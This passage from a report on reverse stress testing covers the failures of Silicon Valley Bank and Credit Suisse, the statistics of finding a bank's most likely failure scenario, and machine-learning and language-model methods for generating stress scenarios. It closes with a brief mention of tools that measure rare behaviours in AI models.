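There is also no evidence that the exercise makes failure less likely. The ECB put all 110 banks through it, so there is no similar group of untested banks to compare them with. Even with such a group, large banks fail so rarely that researchers might have to follow both groups for decades to see a difference. The nearest substitute is to look at banks that failed and check what their tests had covered.

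### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company had a CET1 ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise new capital. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review reports that customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after that. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits.

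The parent had roughly $113 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the announced loss came to about 160 basis points, a little over half of the ECB's target. Depositors also had other reasons to worry. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds SVB meant to hold to maturity, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Few banks have depositors so likely to run, but the case makes it hard to believe a projection in which a bank loses 300 basis points and its depositors barely react.

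SVB's own tests had already shown that it could run short of cash. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, reports that in November 2021 supervisors told the bank its main liquidity scenario was too mild and built up slowly instead of striking at once. SVB introduced a new test in 2022 and failed it. By late summer the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days, and a month later it showed one of about $23 billion over 90 days.

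Managers began to arrange more borrowing, but they had not finished by March 2023. In October 2022 they also changed the test's assumptions, which cut the cash SVB needed for the first 30 days by about $13 billion. The new test still assumed that many depositors would wait more than 30 days before leaving. A check on that assumption found that up to another $27 billion could leave within the first 30 days, but customers took out more than that on 9 March alone.

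The chapter mentions no reverse stress test by SVB, and American regulators only asked banks to consider one. Whether such a test would have helped depends on the chosen failure point. SVB's board set a limit for interest rate risk based only on net interest income, which the bank's model predicted would rise with interest rates. Anyone who used that model to work back from a collapse in income would have arrived at falling rates. SVB prepared for falling rates, and in 2022 it removed its hedges against rising ones. By November, income was falling as rates rose, contrary to the model's prediction.

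SVB had a second measure, the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank will receive minus the present value of what it will pay. The bank had been over its limit on this measure for much of the previous two years. Managers working back from a collapse in the measure would have identified rising interest rates as a cause. If they had started instead from a day on which the bank couldn't pay its depositors, they would have had to ask who those depositors were. Examiners had noted in 2019 that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be volatile at short notice.

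Even the right scenario might not have saved the bank. In April 2022, after the economic value measure went over its limit, managers assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bond holdings. This was the second time they had changed the assumptions behind an unwelcome result, and they could have done the same with a reverse stress test.

The Federal Reserve's own stress test wouldn't have caught the problem either. SVB's first test was not due until 2024, and the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Falling rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

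The Federal Reserve afterwards suggested that supervisors try reverse stress tests, or "pre-mortem" exercises in which people imagine that a bank has failed and explain how. Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, said in June 2023 that supervisors should ask "what would it take to break this institution?" He also called the Federal Reserve's work on this "pretty nascent", according to Fox Business' *Fed exploring ways to speed up bank oversight, strengthen stress tests*. Four months later, in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023) argued that a single recession scenario can't cover the range of plausible risks. He proposed adding more scenarios, which would still run forwards from the shock to the loss.

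### Credit Suisse

Later in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which had failed by the PRA's definition. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, citing the findings of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, reports that the bank had met its capital and liquidity requirements but that its reserves could not contain the loss of confidence.

The Swiss National Bank's stress scenarios assumed a shock to the economy, whereas the crisis grew out of repeated incidents within Credit Suisse, according to The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023). The LCR also overstated how much cash Credit Suisse could spare, because the bank needed a material part of the liquid assets counted in the ratio for its daily operations, as the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* explains. FINMA's chair said the bank survived the withdrawals of October 2022 only because FINMA had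 made it hold extra liquidity since 2020.

In the summer of 2022, FINMA told Credit Suisse to prepare specific crisis measures, such as selling parts of the business, and later to prepare for a sale of the whole bank, according to FINMA (2023). FINMA says in its annual report that this preparation achieved its main aim of protecting creditors, though it is judging its own supervision. These instructions don't show whether Credit Suisse ran reverse stress tests or what they covered, because a bank can plan its response to a crisis without working out which events would cause one.

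## How is the most likely failure scenario calculated?

To find its most likely failure scenario, a bank has to solve an optimisation problem, for which it needs a loss function and a reference distribution. The loss function, *L*(*s*), gives the loss in any scenario *s*, and the reference distribution gives the scenario's density, *f*(*s*). If the bank fails at a loss of *k*, the problem is:

maximise *f*(*s*) over all scenarios *s* with *L*(*s*) ≥ *k*

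*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) maximises the density of scenarios given that the loss has reached *k*. This gives the same answer as maximising the unconditional density over the failure set, because conditioning divides every density in that set by the same number, the probability of failure.

If the risk factors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and their losses simply add up, a short formula gives the most likely failure scenario. Real portfolios rarely meet both conditions, but most published methods start from this case and then relax an assumption.

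### How extreme is a joint move?

With a single normally distributed risk factor, the most likely failure scenario is the one closest to the average. Analysts usually measure that distance in standard deviations, which describe how widely a quantity typically varies. With several factors, they can use the Mahalanobis distance, which *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) interprets as the number of standard deviations in the joint move. This distance accounts for correlation, so a combination of moves that fits the usual pattern counts as less extreme than one that goes against it.

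Suppose that rises in unemployment and falls in house prices have a correlation of 0.5. If unemployment rises by 2 standard deviations and house prices fall by 2, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.3. If house prices rise by 2 instead, the distance is 4.0. The moves are the same size, but the density is about 200 times lower because unemployment and house prices rarely rise together.

To write this as a formula, let *s* be the list of moves away from the average. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of each factor's variance (its standard deviation squared) and each pair's covariance (their correlation times both standard deviations). The squared distance is then

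*d*² = *s*′Σ⁻¹*s*

and the normal density is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2). The scenario with the highest density is therefore the one with the smallest distance. On a chart of two risk factors, all the scenarios at a given distance form an ellipse around the average. If the ellipse grows from the centre, the point where it first touches the failure set is the most likely failure scenario.

### The formula and an example

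Another invented lender, larger than the one in earlier examples, loses 3 units for each standard deviation rise in unemployment and 1 unit for each standard deviation fall in house prices. It fails when its loss reaches 10 units. Its weights are *w* = (3, 1), and its loss is *w*′*s*, the sum of each move multiplied by its weight.

The edge of the failure set is a straight line, and at the best point the ellipse just touches it. There the ellipse and the line run in the same direction, which means that Σ⁻¹*s* is a multiple of *w*, and so *s* is a multiple of Σ*w*. Only one such multiple gives a loss of exactly *k*:

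*s*∗ = *k*Σ*w* / (*w*′Σ*w*)

Putting *s*∗ back into the distance formula gives *d*² = *k*²/(*w*′Σ*w*).

Each entry of Σ*w* is the covariance of one risk factor with the total loss, and *w*′Σ*w* is the variance of the loss. In the most likely failure scenario, each factor therefore moves in proportion to its covariance with the loss. A factor that has no direct effect on the loss still moves if it usually moves with one that does.

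With a correlation of 0.5 and variances of 1, Σ*w* is (3 + 0.5, 1.5 + 1), or (3.5, 2.5), and *w*′Σ*w* is 3 × 3.5 + 2.5 = 13. So *s*∗ is 10/13 times (3.5, 2.5), or (2.69, 1.92). In the most likely failure, unemployment rises by 2.69 standard deviations and house prices fall by 1.92.

The probability of failure follows easily in this case. The loss has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √13, about 3.61, so a loss of 10 is 2.77 standard deviations above the average. The chance of a loss at least that large is about 0.28%. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

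| Correlation | Most likely failure (unemployment, house prices) | Distance | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 1.00) | 3.16 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | (2.69, 1.92) | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 0.9 | (2.53, 2.40) | 2.55 | 0.54% |

A lender that assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.5 would understate its risk of failure by a factor of about 3.5. It would also prepare for a fall in house prices only half as large as in the actual most likely failure scenario.

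### A plausibility score is not a failure probability

Hurlin and colleagues give each scenario a plausibility score, which is the probability that a random scenario would be at least as far from the average. With *n* normally distributed risk factors, the squared distance, *d*², follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. With two factors, the score is exp(−*d*²/2). The lender's most likely failure has a score of about 2.1% at a correlation of 0.5.

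The lender's probability of failure is 0.28%. The score is higher because it includes every scenario outside the ellipse, even booms in which unemployment falls and house prices rise sharply, whereas the lender fails only on one side of the line. If the scenarios cover one year, a board that mistook the score for the probability of failure would expect the lender to fail about once in 47 years instead of once in 360.

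The gap grows with the number of risk factors. Suppose the lender's analysts add eight factors that have no effect on its losses and no correlation with unemployment or house prices. The most likely failure, its distance and the probability of failure all stay the same, but the score rises from 2.1% to 66%. Hurlin and colleagues recommend the score for comparing scenarios across portfolios and model specifications, but this is safe only if the models have the same number of factors.

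Breuer and colleagues had described the same trap in a different problem. They fix a limit on plausibility and look for the worst loss within it, whereas a reverse stress test fixes the loss and looks for the most plausible scenario that causes it. Earlier researchers had set the limit by probability, for example by searching an ellipse that contained 95% of the probability. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two risk managers study the same bond portfolio with the same 95% limit. One uses 150 risk factors. The other describes interest rates in more detail, so uses 310, and finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large. Breuer explains in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* that fixing the Mahalanobis distance instead removes the effect of irrelevant factors.

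In the linear case, the worst loss within a distance *r* is *r* times the standard deviation of the loss. For the larger lender, a limit of 2 gives a worst loss of 7.2 units. A limit of 2.77 gives a worst loss of 10, in the same scenario as before, (2.69, 1.92). The two problems therefore give the same scenarios, but they suit different decisions. A manager who sets the limit at 2 learns that the lender survives every scenario within it, but not how far beyond it the failure point is.

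Breuer and colleagues also proved that when an analyst chooses only one shock, the most plausible values for the other factors are their expected values given that shock. Sparviero and Viola use this rule when they assume a normal distribution. Without that assumption, they average the other assets' returns over past days when the chosen asset had a similar shock.

This works well only if the analyst picks the right shock. If the larger lender's analysts raise unemployment until the lender fails, and let house prices follow, they reach a scenario with unemployment up by 2.86 standard deviations and house prices down by 1.43. Its distance is 2.86, close to the minimum of 2.77. If they start with house prices, they need a fall of 4 standard deviations, with unemployment up by 2. That scenario has about a sixtieth of the density of the most likely failure scenario.

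### When the bell curve doesn't fit

*Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency* (McNeil and Smith, 2012) measures plausibility by depth instead of density. A scenario's depth is the smallest probability on one side of any straight line through it. For the larger lender's most likely failure, the line that gives the smallest probability is the edge of the failure set, so the depth equals the probability of failure, 0.28%.

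For normal distributions, and others whose contours are ellipses, depth and density give the same scenario. For lopsided distributions, the two scenarios can differ a lot. McNeil (2012), in *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*, gives an example with two independent risks, *x* and *y*, which can't be negative and are more often small than large. The firm is ruined when 3*x* + 5*y* reaches 25. If each risk averages 1, the ruin scenario with the highest density is *x* = 0 and *y* = 5. Its depth is zero because there is no probability on one side of the line *x* = 0. The deepest ruin scenario is about *x* = 2.2 and *y* = 3.7. Both are reasonable interpretations of "most likely", but an insurer using density would prepare for an extreme value of *y* alone, while one using depth would prepare for high values of both risks together.

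Glasserman and colleagues rely on past data as far as they can, averaging the risk factors over the past periods in which the loss reached the threshold. This average is a little too severe, because most of those losses exceeded the threshold. In the larger lender's case, the average failure is (2.98, 2.13), about 11% beyond the most likely one. With a normal distribution, the gap shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, but with a Student *t* distribution, which has fatter tails, it doesn't. For the *t* distribution, they therefore multiply the average by (*ν* − 1)/*ν*, where *ν* is the number of degrees of freedom and a lower number means fatter tails. Market data often fit a *ν* of 5 to 7, which gives a multiplier between 0.80 and 0.86.

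In one example, a portfolio has half its money in British pounds and the rest split equally between Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. In the most likely scenario for a loss among the worst 5% of months, the pound falls by 4.4% and the Australian dollar by 5.6% against the US dollar, but the yen rises by 1.0%. The yen's rise makes money for the portfolio, but it belongs in the scenario because the yen tended to rise in the months when the pound fell most. An analyst building the scenario by hand would probably have made every currency fall.

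The method's weakness is that few past periods are bad enough to use. The currency data cover 143 months, so the worst 5% is about seven months. Glasserman and colleagues tested their margins of error on simulated data with five risk factors. With ten extreme observations, ranges that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With 500, they did so about 94% of the time, but few banks have that many extreme observations. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the method to sparse data using the statistics of rare events.

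### Changing the model instead of choosing a scenario

In *Reverse sensitivity testing*, Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2018) look for the smallest change to a probability model that would make its results unacceptable. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has simulated 10,000 years, of which 50 have losses above €100 million. Its model therefore gives a 1 in 200 chance of such a loss, but its managers think the chance is at least 1 in 50. The smallest change that raises the chance to 1 in 50 multiplies the weight of each of those 50 years by 4 and the weight of every other year by about 0.985. The insurer then checks which risk factors change most under the new weights. If reinsurer failures become much more common but storms barely change,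 it would review the model's assumptions about reinsurers first.

The method takes little extra computation because the insurer can reuse simulations it already has, and it is good at showing which of the model's assumptions matter. But it can only reweight events that the model allows. If the model gives an event a probability of zero, any model that allows the event is infinitely far away by this measure, so the search can't find events that the original model left out.

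*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2023) applies the same idea to losses that build up over time. In its starting model, an insurer's claims arrive at a constant average rate and claim sizes always follow the same distribution. After the smallest change that produces a bad year-end result, both the rate and the size distribution depend on the date and on the losses so far. An insurer can use the changed model to estimate how badly one line of business would have to do by mid-year for the insurer's total losses to pass a limit by year-end.

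### From economic shocks to a capital ratio

Most of these methods start from a loss, but bank supervisors care about capital ratios. Hurlin and colleagues build a chain of formulas linking the two for a bank that lends to companies. A scenario consists of a level of geopolitical risk, which they suggest measuring with an index based on newspaper articles, and a set of economic shocks. The scenario changes each borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default. A standard credit model uses those figures to calculate the portfolio's loss, and the bank subtracts that loss from its capital.

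The scenario also increases risk-weighted assets, because loans to weaker borrowers carry higher risk weights. Suppose a bank has 15 units of CET1 capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets. If it loses 2 units of capital while its risk-weighted assets rise to 109, its CET1 ratio falls from 15% to 11.9%. Ignoring the change in risk weights would give a ratio of 13%, which misses the ECB's target.

Hurlin and colleagues set that target incorrectly in their January 2026 paper. They put the failure point at *R*₀ × (1 − 0.03), where *R*₀ is the starting ratio, and present it as a counterpart to the ECB's 300 basis points. This is a fall of 3% *of the ratio*, not of 3 percentage points. A bank that starts at 15% would reach it at 14.55%, after losing only 45 basis points, whereas the ECB's target would be 12%. In the linear case, distance is proportional to the loss, so the error would make the failure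 look nearly seven times closer than it is. The failure point should be *R*₀ − 0.03, and the rest of the method works as before.

Users also have to choose how unlucky the bank is within each scenario. The portfolio loss is a high percentile of the possible losses rather than the average, and Hurlin and colleagues don't fix the percentile. If a bank chooses a very high percentile, mild shocks are enough to cause the failure, because the calculation already assumes that an unusually large number of its borrowers default. Hurlin and colleagues also leave estimating the model on real data for later work, so it is not yet clear how severe the scenarios would be for an actual bank.

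### What wrong inputs do to the answer

The larger lender's example shows how much a wrong loss function can distort the results. Suppose its two shocks make each other worse, because people who lose their jobs default more often when they can't sell their homes for enough to repay the mortgage. When both shocks are adverse, this adds a loss equal to half their product. The most likely failure is then about (2.13, 1.75) instead of (2.69, 1.92), and the probability of failure is about 1.1% instead of 0.28%. A lender that used the linear formula would prepare for a scenario much more severe than one that would already make it fail.

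Breuer and colleagues check for such interactions by applying each shock on its own and adding up the losses. In the lender's corrected scenario, the separate losses make up only 81% of the total, so the rest comes from the combination. Their main example is lending in foreign currencies, where a recession reduces borrowers' incomes and a fall in the home currency increases their debts. They warn that a bank may understate its total risk if it calculates market risk and credit risk separately and adds them up.

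The check works only for risks included in the loss function, so a search can't find a failure caused by loans that the function leaves out. In its 2026 exercise, the ECB found that some banks' simulations had no clear connection to their most important and geopolitically vulnerable portfolios.

A wrong reference distribution can badly distort the probability of failure while barely changing the most likely failure scenario. If the larger lender replaces the normal distribution with a *t* distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and keeps the same variances and correlation, the scenario stays the same but the probability of failure rises from 0.28% to 0.79%. Hurlin and colleagues prove that the scenario stays the same for any loss function. The correction is realistic, because Glasserman and colleagues estimated the degrees of freedom at 5.0 for weekly returns on six stock market indices.

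Using the wrong correlation changes the scenario, but the result may still be useful. If the lender assumes a correlation of 0 when it is actually 0.5, it picks (3, 1), which has about 44% of the density of the true most likely failure. The lender has then prepared for a fairly plausible failure, though not the most likely one. This gives some support to the FSA's decision to let firms rank scenarios without attaching probabilities to them.

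The choice of units can also affect the result. Changing from percentages to standard deviations has no effect, but changing from house prices to their logarithms can move the point of highest density, even though the underlying risks are the same. Managers should therefore treat the most likely failure as a starting point and not rely heavily on its exact values.

### When there are several routes to failure

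The examples so far have one nearest point, but many firms can fail in more than one way. For example, a bank might fail if interest rates rise by 3 standard deviations or fall by 3.1. The rise is the most likely failure scenario, but the fall's probability density is 74% as high.

The computer may report the wrong one of the two. For a complicated loss function, an optimisation program starts from a trial scenario and moves step by step towards better ones until no nearby scenario is an improvement. If it starts among falling rates, it will stop at a fall of 3.1 and report that as the answer. Mathematicians call this a local optimum. Averaging past failures, as Glasserman and colleagues do, would be even worse for this bank. The average of large rises and large falls is close to no change, which is a perfectly safe scenario. (Their proofs assume distributions in which this can't happen.)

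Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, found this pattern in a bank's actual holdings in five currencies from August 2008 to June 2020. For most of the period, large losses came when the exchange rates for the Canadian and Australian dollars moved in one direction. From December 2015 to February 2016, and from March 2020, they mostly came when the rates moved in the opposite direction. Zhou and Nolde split the days into two groups and looked for the most likely failure in each.

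Within each group they used vine copulas to model how the currencies moved together. A copula describes the dependence between variables separately from how each behaves on its own, and a vine copula builds up the dependence among many variables from pairs. Each pair can have its own pattern, so two currencies may crash together even if another two don't. A joint normal distribution can't capture this tendency to crash together, because the link between two factors fades as their moves become more extreme, unless they are perfectly correlated. But vine copulas have many more parameters to estimate from the same limited number of bad days.

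Hurlin and colleagues allow for several routes to failure by starting the optimisation program from many scenarios and keeping the best result. They then collect every failure scenario whose squared distance is within a tolerance, *ε*, of the minimum. With a normal distribution, these scenarios have at least exp(−*ε*/2) times the density of the most likely failure. For the bank exposed to interest rates, a tolerance of 1 sets the cut-off at 61% and includes the fall in rates, while a tolerance of 0.5 sets it at 78% and excludes the fall. No theory determines the right tolerance, so the bank should check whether a slightly larger one adds a new kind of failure.

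The resulting set of scenarios is infinite, but a board can discuss only a few, so Hurlin and colleagues suggest a list of 5 to 12. The list begins with the most likely failure scenario, and each addition is the scenario furthest from all those already chosen, to avoid near-duplicates. They also fix geopolitical risk at several levels and find the most likely economic shocks that would cause the failure at each one. This shows the board, for example, whether a mild level of geopolitical risk would lead to failure only alongside an implausible recession.

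Starting the search from many scenarios makes a wrong answer less likely but can't rule it out. If a route to failure occupies only a small region of a space with hundreds of risk factors, the search may miss it from every starting point. This is one reason researchers have turned to machine learning.

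## Can machine learning find failure scenarios that analysts miss?

Machine-learning methods can try far more combinations of risk factors than a team of analysts can, and some find dangerous ones that standard statistical models miss. Researchers mostly compare these methods with other algorithms, so it is still unclear whether they also find scenarios that human analysts miss.

### Too few disasters to learn from

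A generative model learns from examples and produces new ones like them. A bank could train one on past market data, generate millions of artificial days and look for those that would ruin it. But ruinous days are nearly absent from the data, so a model can reproduce ordinary days well and still get ruinous ones wrong. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, point out that 30 years of daily returns provide only about 7,500 observations, and the older ones may not reflect today's market.

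Generating more artificial data doesn't solve this. Suppose the true chance of a ruinous day is 1 in 1,000, but the bank's records happen to contain unusually few of them, so the trained model puts the chance at 1 in 2,000. As the bank generates more days, its estimate will settle closer to 1 in 2,000. Cetingoz and Lehalle prove more generally that if the model's own error is larger than the bank can tolerate, the chance of getting an acceptable estimate falls to zero as the amount of artificial data grows.

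Another problem is that the usual training objective rewards overall resemblance to the real data, so a model mainly learns the movements that account for most of the variation. Suppose a bank owns one bond and has bet against a similar one. If the two prices vary equally and have a correlation of 0.98, their shared movement accounts for 99% of the variation and the gap between them for only 1%. A generator that always moved both prices together would score very well on the usual measures, but it would imply that the bank could never lose money on the position. Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem showing that simple linear generators keep the largest patterns in the data and drop the rest.

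### Stretching the observations

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) starts from the mathematical theory of very unlikely events. When such an event happens, it almost always happens in one of the least unlikely ways. As the loss that defines failure grows, the scenarios that cause it therefore cluster around the most likely configurations of the risk factors that produce a loss that large. Given a failure, the chance that the risk factors are far from all of these configurations shrinks exponentially.

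This means that moderately bad observations already contain information about much worse ones. Deo's method stretches every observation outwards and keeps those that now cause a large enough loss. If *z* is the size of one shock in an observation and *z*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest, the rule is:

new *z* = *z* × *s*^*κ*, where *κ* = log(1 + *z*) / log(1 + *z*ₘₐₓ)

The stretch factor, *s*, is a number above 1. The largest shock in an observation is multiplied by *s*, and smaller shocks grow by a smaller factor. With *s* = 2, an observation of (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.4), while (3, 3) becomes (6, 6). Stretching therefore preserves whether a crisis came mainly from one risk factor or from both.

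Stretching makes failures much more common in the sample. Deo proves that it doesn't change which configurations are most likely, provided the losses are extreme enough. For a single risk factor with an exponential tail, doubling every value turns a 1 in 10,000 event into a 1 in 100 event. A sample of 1,000 observations would probably contain no such event before stretching and about ten afterwards. The bank can use the stretched sample to see what failures look like, but it can't count the failures in it to estimate how likely they are.

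Deo tested the method on simulated financial networks, using a million draws from the true model to find the right answer. In one network, 30 firms shared 10 insurance risks, and the method had only 250 to 1,000 observations. One rival method only reused the bad observations in the sample. The other was a Gaussian copula, which links the risk factors as a joint normal distribution does. Deo gave it the correct distribution for each individual factor.

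When failure was defined as a loss exceeded only 1 time in 1,000, the Gaussian copula produced no failures in 100,000 draws, while a correct model would have produced about 100. An analyst relying on the copula would have concluded that such a loss was practically impossible. Deo's method closely matched the true distribution of losses, share of firms in distress and concentration of losses among those firms. It also outperformed both alternatives on a network of 30 banks that owed one another money, though that comparison used a milder threshold, the worst 1% of losses.

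The method creates each new scenario by stretching an actual observation, so it can't find a route to failure that has left no trace in the data. It also assumes that losses grow roughly in proportion to the shocks once the shocks are large. A sudden jump in losses, as when depositors start a run, matters less in the theory as shocks grow, but such a jump may cause an actual bank to fail.

### Which risks become large together

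*Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) covers risks with heavier tails, where the chance of an extreme value falls according to a power law. For these risks, the size of an extreme shock is almost independent of its direction (the proportions in which the risk factors move), so the method can learn the two separately.

An observation of (4, 3), for example, has a length of 5 and a direction of (0.8, 0.6). From 1,000 observations, Gupta and Deo keep the 100 longest and train a generative model on the directions of those 100. They use the lengths to estimate how quickly the power law falls. To create a scenario, they generate a direction, draw a length independently from the power law and multiply the two. A direction of (0.8, 0.6) with a length of 20 gives (16, 12), which may be far worse than anything in the data. In their simulations the power law has an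 exponent of 2.5, so about 18% of the lengths above the cut-off are more than twice the cut-off and 0.3% are more than ten times it.

Gupta and Deo prove that a generator gets the chances of rare joint losses right only if it preserves both the power law and the pattern of directions. Matching each risk separately, or even every pair of risks, isn't enough. For example, two markets could each have three firms. In the first, each firm has a 1 in 100 chance of failing alone in a given year, and all three have a 1 in 100 chance of failing together. In the second, each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of failing without the third firm. No other failures occur in either market. In both markets, a given firm has a 2 in 100 chance of failing and a given pair has a 1 in 100 chance of failing together, but all three firms can fail at once only in the first.

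A reverse stress test requires still more of the generator, because it looks for the failure scenario with the highest density. A generator might get every probability almost right and still have a narrow spike of density in a remote region. The spike would contain very little probability, but an optimisation program would report it as the most likely failure scenario. Gupta and Deo prove that their method avoids such spikes under their assumptions.

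They tested the method on a simulated network of 20 firms and 10 risks. They looked at events in which all 20 firms were in distress, which had a 1 in 200 chance of occurring, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. For each firm they estimated the loss it would exceed in a tenth of these events, and they recorded the largest error among the 20 firms. The median error was about 15% for their method, 25% for an estimate based only on the few bad observations, and 47% for a fitted *t* copula, a common model that allows for joint crashes but assumes they follow a symmetrical pattern that these data didn't have. All three methods estimated the concentration of losses among firms to within 1%, because errors in the overall size of the losses largely cancel out in that measure.

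In another experiment, they looked for the most likely scenario in which all five firms of a smaller network were in distress. The table gives each method's average squared error and the density of its answer as a share of the true maximum:

| Chance of the event | Method | Squared error | Share of maximum density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Gupta and Deo | 0.059 | 88% |
| 1 in 50 | *t* copula | 0.193 | 71% |
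| 1 in 100 | Gupta and Deo | 0.066 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | *t* copula | 0.095 | 79% |

The new method does better on both events, but its advantage is smaller for the rarer one, which is discouraging for a method designed for rare events. Neither event was very rare, since a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of the first and 10 of the second. The theory covers failures absent from the sample, but this experiment doesn't test that case.

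### Scenarios written by language models

These generators only recombine the risk factors that an analyst has given them. If the data have no column for cyberattacks, they cannot generate a cyberattack scenario. A language model is trained on text about cyberattacks, blockades and pandemics, so it can suggest events missing from a bank's data.

Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, built a system that uses a language model to generate stress scenarios, and reran it in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The system gives the model the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for a G7 economy, sometimes with recent headlines, and prompts it for a severe but coherent scenario. The model returns figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, an explanation,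 and a list of exposed industries. Separate software then calculates the losses on an investment portfolio. This is an ordinary stress test, but a bank could use the same system to propose candidate scenarios for a reverse stress test.

An automatic filter for extreme or contradictory figures rejected only 2 of GPT's 840 scenarios and 96 of Llama's. Soleimani warns that passing the filter shows only that a scenario is well formed, and an economist might still find it unrealistic.

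The severity of GPT's scenarios came mostly from the instructions, which gave a range for how far growth should fall below the forecast. GPT's averages were within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of each range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall dropped from 3.85 points to 2.20, and GPT still labelled 95% of these milder scenarios "severe". Banks also mislabelled mild scenarios as severe before 2008. The ten most damaging scenarios in the main run all came from the same one of the 30 instruction templates.

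A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the numbers make sense. Soleimani had the models report both the level of each variable and its change from the forecast, then checked whether the change equalled the level minus the forecast. GPT's figures were always consistent, but about 90% of Llama's accepted scenarios had at least one figure that was off by more than half a percentage point. Soleimani also measured the spread of the figures and found that GPT kept close to the middle of each range. A reader of the explanations would not have noticed Llama's errors or GPT's narrow spread.

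Soleimani also used a text classifier to score how severe each explanation sounded and compared the scores with the fall in growth. The correlation was only about 0.12 for GPT and 0.06 for Llama. It may be weak partly because the classifier was inaccurate, since nobody had checked its scores against expert judgement. Still, a board can't assume that a scenario has severe figures because its explanation sounds severe. For a reverse stress test, the bank should run the figures through its own loss model to check that they reach the failure point.

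Soleimani advises having people set the severity and using the model to write the story and identify the exposed industries. The system doesn't reliably reproduce individual scenarios. When Soleimani repeated the GPT run with identical inputs, the average losses barely changed, but only 54% of the growth figures were the same.

### Searching a simulator

If a bank or an engineer has a simulator of the system, a program can search it for failures instead of learning from past data.

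Aviation researchers developed adaptive stress testing to examine collision-avoidance software, where the failure is two aircraft coming dangerously close. A search program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as sensor errors and the other pilot's manoeuvres, and learns by trial and error which choices lead to a failure. Its score for a run is:

score = sum of log *p*(*xₜ*) over all steps − a penalty if the run ends without a failure

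Here *p*(*xₜ*) is the probability of the disturbance chosen at step *t*. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path gets the best score among the runs that end in failure. The penalty is larger the further a run ends from failure, which lets the program learn from near misses. This is again a search for the most likely failure scenario, but the scenario is now a sequence of events instead of a single point.

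The first invented lender fails when unemployment rises by 4 points. Suppose a sudden 4-point jump has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Unemployment could also rise one point at a time, with a 1 in 10 chance of the first rise and a 1 in 2 chance of each of the next three. This gradual path has a 1 in 80 chance (1/10 × 1/8) and scores −4.4, while the jump scores −6.9. The program would report the gradual path, which an analyst looking only for sudden shocks might miss. But if the simulator wrongly treated the rises as independent, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the gradual path would have a 1 in 10,000 chance and the program would report the jump.

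Scenario discovery comes from policy analysis, where people often can't agree on any probabilities. Analysts run a plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions, mark those in which it fails, and use an algorithm to find simple ranges of a few inputs that contain most of the failures. They judge each set of ranges by its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, and by its density, the share of the combinations inside it that fail. (This is a different use of the word from probability density.)

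Suppose the lender's managers spread their runs evenly over unemployment rises of 0 to 4 points and house-price falls of 0 to 20%, and half of the combinations cause failure. If the algorithm selects rises of at least 2 points and falls of at least 10%, every combination in those ranges causes failure, but the ranges contain only half of the failures. If it widens the ranges to at least 1 point and at least 5%, they contain 88% of the failures, but only 78% of the combinations in them cause failure.

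A board can understand such a rule much more easily than a cloud of simulated points, and nobody has to supply a reference distribution. Without one, however, the managers learn the conditions under which the plan fails but not how likely it is to fail. The percentages also depend on the ranges the managers chose to explore.

### Looking for rare behaviour in AI models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They can specify a bad behaviour as the failure point and look for inputs that produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Bloom, which generates test situations for a chosen behaviour and measures how often and how severely it appears. The measured frequency depends on which situations Bloom generates. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses conversations more like those of real users,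 but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

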